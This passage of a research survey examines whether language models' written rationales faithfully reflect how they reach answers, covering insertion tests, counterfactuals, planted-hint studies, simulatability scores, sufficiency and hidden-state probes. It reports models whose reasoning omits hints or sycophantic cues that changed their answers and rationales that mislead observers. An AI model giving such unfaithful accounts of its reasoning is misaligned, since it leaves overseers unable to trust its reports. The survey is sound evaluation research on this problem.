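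To avoid this, the 2025 study treats the rationale as a classifier that sorts inserted words into influential and uninfluential. It plots the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned, with one point for each length instruction. The area under the curve, called F-AUROC, is 0.5 for rationales that carry no information about influence and 1 for perfect ones. The short and long rationales in the table would together score about 0.87.

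On this measure, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and scores on every measure in the study rose with accuracy on the task. Siegel and colleagues do not conclude that scale will solve the problem. The tasks all involve common sense, so a capable model's real reasons may well be the ones a person would give. Such a model could score well by writing what people find plausible, without reporting how it reached its answer. The tests would be more informative on tasks where a model does better by using information that people would object to, but the study included none.

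Counting mentions also ignores what the rationale says about the word, so "The colour of the building is irrelevant" would count as a mention of the colour. A rationale that only listed every adjective and adverb in the input might also score well, because the researchers insert only those kinds of words. They tried using language models to judge whether a rationale gave the word as a reason, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

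When a rationale doesn't mention the edit that changed a prediction, it sometimes gives a reason that cannot explain the change. One text described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether the older man was outdoors. It gave "entailment" a probability of 0.2 per cent, with the rationale that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the probability rose to 93.8 per cent. The new rationale was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but he was also sweeping the ground in the original text.

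The tests can also miss real reasons. If a patient's fever is enough for a NEGATIVE label, adding "severe" before "pain" may barely change the probabilities, even if the model would rely on the pain in a patient without a fever. A rationale that mentions the severe pain would then score lower for naming a word with little measured influence.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

Instead of choosing the edit themselves, researchers can ask the model to make it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen and colleagues asked models for three kinds of explanation and checked each by having the model classify an edited text:

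- For a counterfactual explanation, the model edits the text so that its label would change. The check is whether the label does change.
- For feature attribution, the model lists the words it needs for its answer. The researchers black out those words, and the model should then answer "unknown".
- For redaction, the model blacks out the words itself, and should again answer "unknown".

They call these self-consistency checks. Each check runs in a new conversation, because if the request for a negative version of a review is still in the model's context, the model may classify the rewritten review as negative based on the request alone.

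The study tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon and one of Mistral on film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions and a set of sentence pairs, using only items that the model had labelled correctly. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For film reviews, the most faithful explanations were counterfactuals for Llama 2, feature attribution (a list of important words) for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's counterfactuals were reliable only for film reviews, and its lists of important words only for the sentence pairs and one of the question sets. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

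A model might answer "unknown" because blacked-out text looks strange, whichever words are missing. Madsen and colleagues are somewhat reassured that attribution and redaction gave similar results, since in redaction the model produces the altered text itself. This argument is not strong, because both altered texts contain the same markers. A model that blacked out the whole text would also pass the check, though they did not see models do this.

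Madsen and colleagues' method cannot check an ordinary free-text rationale, because such a rationale does not specify an edit to the input. They conclude that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations more than the kinds they could test.

A counterfactual that changes the label may still reveal little about how the model decides. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, describe a model that predicts heart disease for a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A clinician asks what would have to be different, and the model answers that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If the label actually changes at 130, the answer is correct but overstates how far his blood pressure would have to fall. A minimal counterfactual, the smallest edit that changes the label, would be more useful.

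In free text, nobody can search every possible edit for the smallest. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three small artificial datasets about income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of two to four features. They obtained the model's label for every combination, which told them exactly where its answers changed. They then measured how far each counterfactual overshot:

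excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the nearest case with a different label. The distance d is the average difference between two cases across all features, with each feature scaled to its range, so d is at most 1.

When the researchers simply asked for counterfactuals, the seven models nearly always changed their labels. OpenAI's o3 did so every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.89 per cent of counterfactuals were minimal.

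When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that changed the label fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Exact matches with a minimal counterfactual rose to 14.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of the failures. With Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, 91.4 per cent of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, so unstable labels did not explain them. The reasoning models could also compute the distances almost perfectly. But in 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answers and treated the question as if it were about another model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

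This weakens any test that measures only whether the label changed, including Madsen and colleagues' check on counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues say the same limitation applies to *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that models usually produce counterfactuals that change the label, but it did not examine whether the edits were minimal.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Larger models were much more likely to write edits that changed their own labels. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of size. Mayne and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between a model's general ability and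 its success, but used a stricter measure. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, which they say does not show that an edit was the smallest possible. Larger models may also be better at writing a review that anyone would call negative, which takes editing skill but no knowledge of their own decisions.

They also checked what share of each model's edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. Larger models did better here too, with a correlation of 0.78. When the researchers told models to identify the reasons for the label before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the human evidence, but they changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt made the explanations look better but match the model's behaviour less well. Judging the explanations only by their agreement with human evidence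 would therefore have favoured the wrong prompt.

### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that write their reasoning before the answer mention influences unrelated to the content of the text. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Turpin's team added a suggested answer to the question, gave the model worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), or edited the question to encourage a stereotyped answer. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if it did not mention a change that had altered the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the suggestions shifted answers significantly without appearing in the reasoning.

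In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. It usually did not. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that these earlier rates of acknowledgement were as low as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and 35.5 per cent for hints in a category Young calls consistency.

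These rates cover only the questions on which a hint changed that model's answer, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. Some answers may also have changed by chance between runs, in which case there was no influence to mention. Even so, a range of 50 percentage points suggests that failing to mention hints is not inherent to reasoning models.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not detect the hint's influence, so we should not expect it to report that influence. Even if they are right, the reader still gets a rationale that omits an important cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible if faithfulness is a matter of degree, since the reasoning may report several real steps and omit one influence. The omission matters more when the answer would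 have been different without the hint, as was the case in these tests.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure only self-consistency, because a model might produce its labels and rationales through separate processes, which may not even share parameters. These processes could still agree on every edited input a researcher tries, so Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

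They also ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. The results would probably agree more closely if all the tests measured faithfulness. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the label and to the rationale, and it agreed best with the insertion test. They could not tell whether self-consistency is linked to model size, but the later study of 75 models found a clear link.

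Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that inserting a word does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If adding "joyous" changes the probabilities, the model's decision depends on that word in that sentence, and one can check whether the rationale reflects this. They add that tests that look inside a model can also be unsound. One method searched for internal signals that track whether a statement is true, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

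This reply works better for failures than for passes. When "greyish" moves a prediction by more than 90 percentage points and the rationale gives a reason that was already there before the edit, the rationale has left out a demonstrated influence, whatever happened inside the model. A pass shows only that the rationale contained the right word on the inputs tested. Atanasova and colleagues accept this limit for their own test, but suggest that finding few failures after a thorough search with a good editing model could be some evidence of faithfulness.

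## Do rationales let a reader predict the model's other answers?

Insertion tests check whether a rationale mentions one word. Readers usually also want a rationale to help them predict what the model will do with similar texts. A model is simulatable to the degree that an observer (a person or another model) can predict its answers. Like the consistency measures in *FRAME*, tests of simulatability compare the observer's predictions with and without the rationale.

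Suppose the classifier answers NEGATIVE to "The swelling has gone down but the fever has not gone" and writes "The patient still has a fever." The observer must then predict its label for "The swelling has gone down and the fever has gone". The rationale gives the observer reason to expect a different label, and if the label does change, the rationale has helped. But if the classifier answers NEGATIVE whenever a sentence contains the word "fever", the label will stay the same and the rationale will have misled the observer.

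### Rationales that give the label away

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had an observer predict the label of the same input that the rationale explained. A rationale can make this prediction easy by restating the label. The observer might also have guessed the label from the input alone, in which case the rationale should not be credited with the correct prediction.

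Their correction begins with a gain for each item. The gain is 1 if the observer is right only with the rationale, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. A rationale leaks if the observer can name the label from the rationale without seeing the input. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and gives the two averages equal weight:

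LAS = ½ (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking)

Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak. For those 90, the observer gets 63 labels right from the input alone and all 90 with the rationale, a gain of 30 points. For the other 10, it gets 7 right from the input alone and 5 with the rationale, a loss of 20 points. The plain gain is 25 points, from 70 to 95 per cent, but LAS is only 5 points.

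The table shows the results on CoS-E v1.0, where T5-Base models wrote the rationales and another T5-Base model was the observer.

| Source of the rationale | Observer's accuracy with input and rationale (%) | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 |
| One model, rationale depends on its label | 92.3 | −1.3 |
| One model, rationale does not depend on its label | 81.1 | −7.1 |
| One rationale per possible answer, then a label | 88.5 | 10.3 |
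| One rationale, then a label from input and rationale | 82.2 | 3.8 |

The rationales that gave the observer its highest accuracy had a slightly negative LAS. Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself, since about 85 per cent of the human rationales for CoS-E and about 97 per cent of those for e-SNLI leak. But because LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, the 3 per cent of human rationales on e-SNLI that do not leak determine half of the score. Within the leaking group, the observer still gets credit for reading the label from the rationale.

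To check the automatic observer, three of the researchers made the predictions themselves for 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the observer's (0.53), but their gains for individual items correlated only moderately (0.29). The researchers also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the rationale gave the label away, and LAS had no clear relationship with the ratings. People may therefore rate rationales highly partly because they repeat the answer.

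### Predicting the answer to a related question

The label of one input does not determine the label of a different input, so asking about a related input largely removes this shortcut. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this design to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Mayne, Kang and colleagues developed it because the newest models had largely stopped following planted hints, which left few cases for tests that count unacknowledged hints.

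The questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Most are tables, and the researchers turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question. For the related question, they chose another real case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. They used a separate procedure for the moral dilemmas. Each dataset provided 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

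Five language models served as observers. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the model's answer to the latter with and without the rationale. Because the observer always had the original answer, a rationale that only repeated it would add nothing. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the observers' errors that the rationales removed:

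NSG = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The observers predicted Gemma 3 4B's answers with an average accuracy of 70.37 per cent without rationales and 81.19 per cent with them, so their wrong predictions fell from about 30 in 100 to about 19. This gives an NSG of (0.8119 − 0.7037) / (1 − 0.7037), or 36.5 per cent, which was the highest score. The lowest was 11.0 per cent, for Qwen 3 0.6B.

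| Model | Accuracy without rationale (%) | Accuracy with rationale (%) | NSG (%) | All five observers wrong with rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

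The study calls the cases in the last column highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The rate may overstate how often rationales mislead, because it counts every case where all five observers were wrong when given the rationale, even if they would have been wrong without it.

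Even with the best rationales, nearly two-thirds of the observers' errors remained. Some were unavoidable because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. An observer that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8 per cent, more than twice the measured 35.6 per cent.

Part of the gain came from observers predicting fewer changes of answer that didn't happen. Without rationales, they predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, compared with 12 to 20 per cent with rationales. Any text that made the observers more cautious about predicting a change would have helped, even an unfaithful one. Observers that predicted better without rationales also gained less from them. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent (an NSG of about 23 per cent) and Qwen 3 32B from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent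 (an NSG of about 34 per cent).

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, meaning that its rationales made the observers considerably worse at predicting its other answers. In the breast cancer data, highly misleading rationales were 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. They were no more likely than usual when the patients differed in degree of malignancy, the feature that influenced the answers most.

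Questions built from tables are also simpler than ordinary text. The researchers tried the method on written scenarios about social stereotypes, using a language model to write the related questions. NSG was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. These scores are similar to those for the moral dilemmas, so the drop may be due to the subject, but the main result may not carry over to notes or conversations.

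### Do models know something special about themselves?

To test whether any sensible rationale for the same answer would help the observers as much, the researchers replaced each rationale with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used the three best models from each family and excluded observers related to either the model being predicted or the model that wrote the rationale.

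| Family | NSG with own rationale (%) | NSG with another model's rationale (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave a company. GPT-5.2's rationale stressed the employee's short time there, while Sonnet's cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five observers predicted each model's answer for this second employee correctly from that model's own rationale and incorrectly from the other model's.

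*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have knowledge about themselves that an outside observer cannot obtain. A model's own rationales helped observers predict its answers more than other models' rationales did, but the differences, though statistically reliable, are small. Rationales from other models gave observers 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned did not depend on self-knowledge. The model's own rationales added roughly one extra correct prediction per 100.

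The comparison is also too narrow to establish the conclusion, because the other model explained only its own answer, which happened to match the first model's. Two models that agree about one employee may rely on different features, as GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did, so each rationale may simply fit the model that wrote it. Showing that an outsider could not have the same knowledge would require giving an outside model many of the first model's answers and asking it to describe the pattern. If the first model's own rationales still predicted its answers better than that description did, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

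A model could have the advantage without introspection. If training has left it with a strong association between low pay and leaving a job, that association can shape both the answer and the rationale, so the two fit even though the model has not observed how it decided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation than introspection, which is that models learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

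Access to a private reasoning trace may also explain part of the advantage, but it cannot explain all of it. The Gemma 3 models write no such trace and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest. GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The results with swapped rationales do not refute this, because shared parameters could produce the same results without such access.

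### Is the rationale enough to fix the label?

A rationale can help an observer even if it omits much of what determined the label. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) asked in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* whether rationales are sufficient, meaning they contain enough to account for the model's output.

Sufficiency is easier to test when the explanation is a list of features. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) keeps one feature that the model cited, hides or removes the others that can vary, and runs the model three times. The score is the share of valid answers that match the original. A sentence such as "The patient still has a fever" does not mark out a part of the input to keep. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath therefore look at other inputs that could have had the same rationale, and let the model itself write them. As their conference slides set it out, the test has four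 steps:

1. The model labels an input and writes a rationale.
2. Given the rationale, the model writes alternative inputs.
3. The model labels each alternative with the original task prompt.
4. The researchers compare the labels with the model's output for the original input.

For an input x, label y and rationale r, sufficiency requires that

p(y ∣ x) = ∫ p(y ∣ x′) p(x′ ∣ r) dx′

The left side is the model's label distribution for the original input. The right side is its average label distribution over the alternatives x′, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one given the rationale. Suppose the model gives NEGATIVE a probability close to 1 for the fever sentence. It then writes ten other sentences that fit the rationale "The patient still has a fever" and labels six NEGATIVE and four NEUTRAL. The rationale is not sufficient, because something else in the original sentence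 must have pushed the probability of NEGATIVE so high.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath prove that if the model's output varies among inputs with the same rationale, the rationale can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "The patient still has a fever" might be enough to predict the model's label in a ward where everyone with a fever is getting worse, but not among outpatients if some with a fever are recovering. Their score, SCSuff, uses the model's own distribution over possible inputs, which they consider favourable to the model.

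Even so, they found that rationales were generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to the model's size, accuracy or output uncertainty. SCSuff agreed with tests that use planted changes where such tests were possible. Unlike those tests, it does not require researchers to guess in advance what might have influenced the model.

A rationale of a sentence or two will often fail the sufficiency test, even if it is useful, because it leaves out details that matter in some cases. A rationale that copied out the whole input would pass easily, because only the original input would fit it. The test also relies on the model's skill at writing alternative inputs, so a model could fail because it wrote odd ones.

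*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The paper covers explanations based on input features, but the same could well happen with NSG and SCSuff. The main findings from NSG and SCSuff are nevertheless compatible, because NSG measures whether a rationale is better than none and SCSuff measures whether it is enough. Rationales that remove only a third of an observer's errors are helpful but insufficient.

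NSG and SCSuff also use different inputs. NSG uses real cases close to the original, and for Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the cases became less similar. SCSuff uses inputs that the rationale could describe according to the model, and these may be far from the original. A clinician could reasonably use a rationale to guess how the model would classify a very similar patient, but not every patient the rationale fits.

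The two studies differ more on model size. NSG rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, whereas SCSuff was only weakly related to size. But NSG showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models, so size may matter mainly for very small models.

### Can training make rationales more faithful?

Developers can use observers' scores of rationales in training. In 2020, Hase and colleagues rewarded rationales that helped an observer predict the label when the observer also had the input, and penalised those that revealed the label on their own. For one CoS-E model, the share of rationales that leaked the label fell from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent and LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1. However, with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, and that was for a different model.

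Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. The models write this reasoning before they answer. In one version of the training, the original question contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is no", and the related question is the same question without the cue. In the other, a language model writes the related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".

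The observer reads the question, reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the related question. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the observer's prediction correct. For cues, the instructions tell it to state outright that the cue influenced it. Training then makes the successful reasoning r⁺ and its answer y⁺ more probable, and the failed versions r⁻ and y⁻ less probable:

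loss = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ ∣ x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ ∣ x))

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the observer, compared with seeing the answer alone. The formula omits a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite.

For cues, Hase and Potts scored the observer by the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers it detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it did not flag. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On sentence pairs from SNLI, the collection behind e-SNLI, detection rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. An observer that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

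One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it was not. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and agreed, without saying that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it first argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The model still deferred to the user, but the observer could now tell what it would have answered without the user's opinion.

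The related questions written by a language model produced much smaller gains, about 2 points. The reasoning added 2.4 points to the observer's accuracy on SNLI, up from 1.5, and 3.0 points on a set of questions about justice, also up from 1.5. On two other datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, there was no improvement.

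The large gains could partly reflect training for the test, because the rewritten examples contained the same statements about a cue's influence that the observer was looking for. But the model did not cause many false alarms, as it would have if it had only learned to report an influence whenever a cue appeared. The improvement also extended to kinds of cue that were absent from training. The model therefore seems to have learned something about when cues change its answers.

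The model learned a narrow skill. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, although both kinds changed the model's answers about equally often. Skill with cues did not transfer to the language model's related questions, or the other way round. A model that had learned to report its reasons in general should have improved on both kinds of cue and on the related questions. Sun similarly found that training on one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve others.

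The risk of optimising the measure is easier to see when the measure doesn't depend on the model's decisions. In *Faithful Explanation Regeneration via Cauchy–Schwarz Mixture Information Bottleneck*, Wang and Du (2026) trained a system based on GPT-2 Small, a small, older language model, to rewrite poor rationales. The system compresses a rationale into a set of numbers T, then writes a new rationale from T, the old rationale, the context c and the label y. A second component, the verifier, predicts y from c and T. Training penalises the system by −log q(y ∣ c, T), where q is the probability the verifier gives to y.

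The verifier's accuracy with this penalty was 82.0 per cent on ECQA and 83.6 per cent on e-SNLI, compared with 79.1 and 79.5 per cent without it. These scores measure what the training rewarded. The labels also come from the datasets, so the verifier checks whether a rationale supports the correct answer, and would give the same score however the original model had reached its decision.

Human judges gave the rewritten rationales 2.46 out of 3 for faithfulness, compared with 1.82 for rationales obtained by prompting. But the judges were asked whether the rationale supported the given answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Wang and Du acknowledge that the verifier is not a causal test of faithfulness. In their comparison, a model fine-tuned only to produce explanations like those in the datasets had higher verifier accuracy (82.4 per cent on ECQA and 87.2 per cent on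 e-SNLI) than the method designed for faithfulness.

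## Do rationales match what happens inside the model?

Tests based on edited inputs or related questions use only the model's outputs, so Parcalabescu and Frank say they measure self-consistency. Researchers with access to the model can compare a rationale with the computation by checking whether the same input words drive the label and the rationale, or by looking for the rationale's concepts in the numbers the model computes to produce its label.

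### Comparing the words behind the label and the rationale

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, takes the first approach. It resembles feature importance agreement but needs no retraining and scores each input separately. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input words, and the winnings are the probability of an output. A word's effect can depend on which other words are present, so the method averages the effect over every order in which the words could be added.

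Suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities for the two-word text "fever gone":

| Words the model receives | Probability of NEGATIVE |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| "fever" | 0.80 |
| "gone" | 0.20 |
| "fever gone" | 0.40 |

Adding "fever" raises the probability by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.20 if "gone" is already there, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Adding "gone" lowers the probability by 0.10 or 0.40, so its value is −0.25. The two values add up to 0.10, which is the difference between the full text and no text. For N words, the value of word j is

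φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of words that does not include j. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the probability of the output when the model receives only the words in S.

CC-SHAP computes these values for the label and for every token of the rationale. It divides each value by the sum of the absolute values to get the word's share, then averages the shares over the rationale's tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the label's shares and the rationale's. It is 1 if the shares have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

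In the example, the label's shares are 0.58 for "fever" and −0.42 for "gone". If the rationale "The patient has a fever" has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.74. If "Fever is mentioned, although it has gone" has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, it scores only 0.16, even though it mentions both words that affected the label. This is because "gone" in the input made the label NEGATIVE less likely but made the model more likely to write "gone" in the rationale. So CC-SHAP can give a rationale a lower score for mentioning evidence against the label.

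The calculation is also approximate. For a text of 20 tokens, CC-SHAP would sample 41 of the more than one million possible subsets. Even so, the calculation takes about four minutes per example.

On e-SNLI, the average CC-SHAP scores for label-first rationales ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 across the 11 models, so the words that influenced the labels poorly matched those that influenced the rationales. Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 in its basic version and 0.13 in its chat version, and Mistral 7B showed a similar difference. Falcon 40B scored lower in its chat version, falling from 0.10 to 0.01. Each average comes from only 100 items, but CC-SHAP varied little between repeated runs, unlike the other tests in the study.

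Parcalabescu and Frank consider a rationale faithful only if the input contributes similarly to the rationale and the label. That seems too strict, because a model has to choose a subject, tense and word order to write a rationale but not to produce a label. Low similarity scores are therefore only weak evidence that a rationale is unfaithful.

### Looking for concepts in the hidden states

CC-SHAP shows which words mattered but not what the model made of them. To find out, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, examine hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Their method has three steps:

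1. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, finds the concepts that the rationale gives as reasons.
2. An interpretability method tests whether each concept is present in the hidden states, or whether it influences the label.
3. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass.

The January 2026 version of the paper covers label-first rationales from three sizes of Gemma 2 and from Mistral 7B. The models classify news articles on four subjects from the AG News dataset and contract clauses of four types from the Ledgar dataset. Each dataset has a fixed list of concepts, such as "sports events" or "notice periods".

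To represent a concept, the researchers subtract the average hidden state of texts without it from the average for texts with it. The result is a vector c. They then remove the concept from a new text by changing the hidden state h of the last token:

h ← h − λc

They do this in every layer where the concept is detectable, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fit a straight line to the probability of the label:

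p(label) = β₀ + β₁λ

If removing "sports events" lowers the probability of "sport" from 0.90 to 0.50 along a straight line, β₁ is −0.40. A concept that supports the label should have a negative slope, but the paper's formula counts a concept as important only if the slope is positive. This is probably a slip in the written formula. If the code uses the same formula, the scores count concepts as important when removing them makes the label more probable.

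In one Ledgar example, a rationale cited obligations after termination, the duration of surviving terms and the survival of payment obligations. Two of the three passed, so the rationale scored 0.67. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | AG News accuracy | Faithfulness, correct labels | Faithfulness, wrong labels | Ledgar accuracy | Faithfulness, correct labels | Faithfulness, wrong labels |
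|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5 | 54.6 | 65.1 | 40.3 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 58.1 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

The two larger Gemma models label AG News equally well, but the faithfulness of their rationales differs by about 20 points. This gap may be real, or the concept vectors may work better in one model than in the other. The researchers accepted any concept that they could detect with an F1 score above 60 per cent, which is a low threshold. The AG News list also contains near-synonyms, such as "global politics", "international relations" and "foreign affairs". Removing one probably removes much of the others, so a rationale could cite the wrong one and still pass. The score also doesn't penalise omissions, so a rationale that cites one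 real influence and leaves out a stronger one scores 100 per cent.

Bhan and colleagues also used questions that require two facts, such as the country of origin of the person who directed the film *Persona*. The model has to identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. For these questions they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt ("What is the following?") and has a model describe it. A rationale counts as faithful if the person it names appears in at least one of these descriptions. In one case, a model correctly named the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse as William Chomsky, but its rationale named her husband as Morris Halle. The descriptions included her actual husband, Noam Chomsky.

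For correct answers, the share of faithful rationales rose with model size, from 48.4 per cent for Gemma 2 2B to 68.8 per cent for the 27B model. Adding a vector associated with faithful rationales to the models' hidden states made 9 to 11 per cent of the unfaithful rationales pass the faithfulness test.

The researchers also checked whether NeuroFaith helps to locate errors. Suppose a model gives the wrong country and its rationale names the wrong director. If the rationale is faithful, telling the model who the director was should help more than it would if the rationale had named the right one. The researchers ran this check and two similar ones on 352 questions, comparing NeuroFaith with the insertion test and, for the two smaller models, with input attributions. NeuroFaith did best in six of the nine comparisons. In two of the nine, however, the rationales it marked as faithful located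 errors less well than those it marked as unfaithful.

### Copied words and attribution methods

Extractive rationales are easier to compare with input attributions because both consist of words from the text. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four open-weight models classify short film reviews by sentiment and look for signs of forced labour in news articles. When a model answered correctly, they asked it to copy out its evidence.

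They compared the copied words with human annotations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For forced labour, it was 0.12 to 0.17 on abuse of vulnerability but 0.21 to 0.48 on excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" are an obvious clue.

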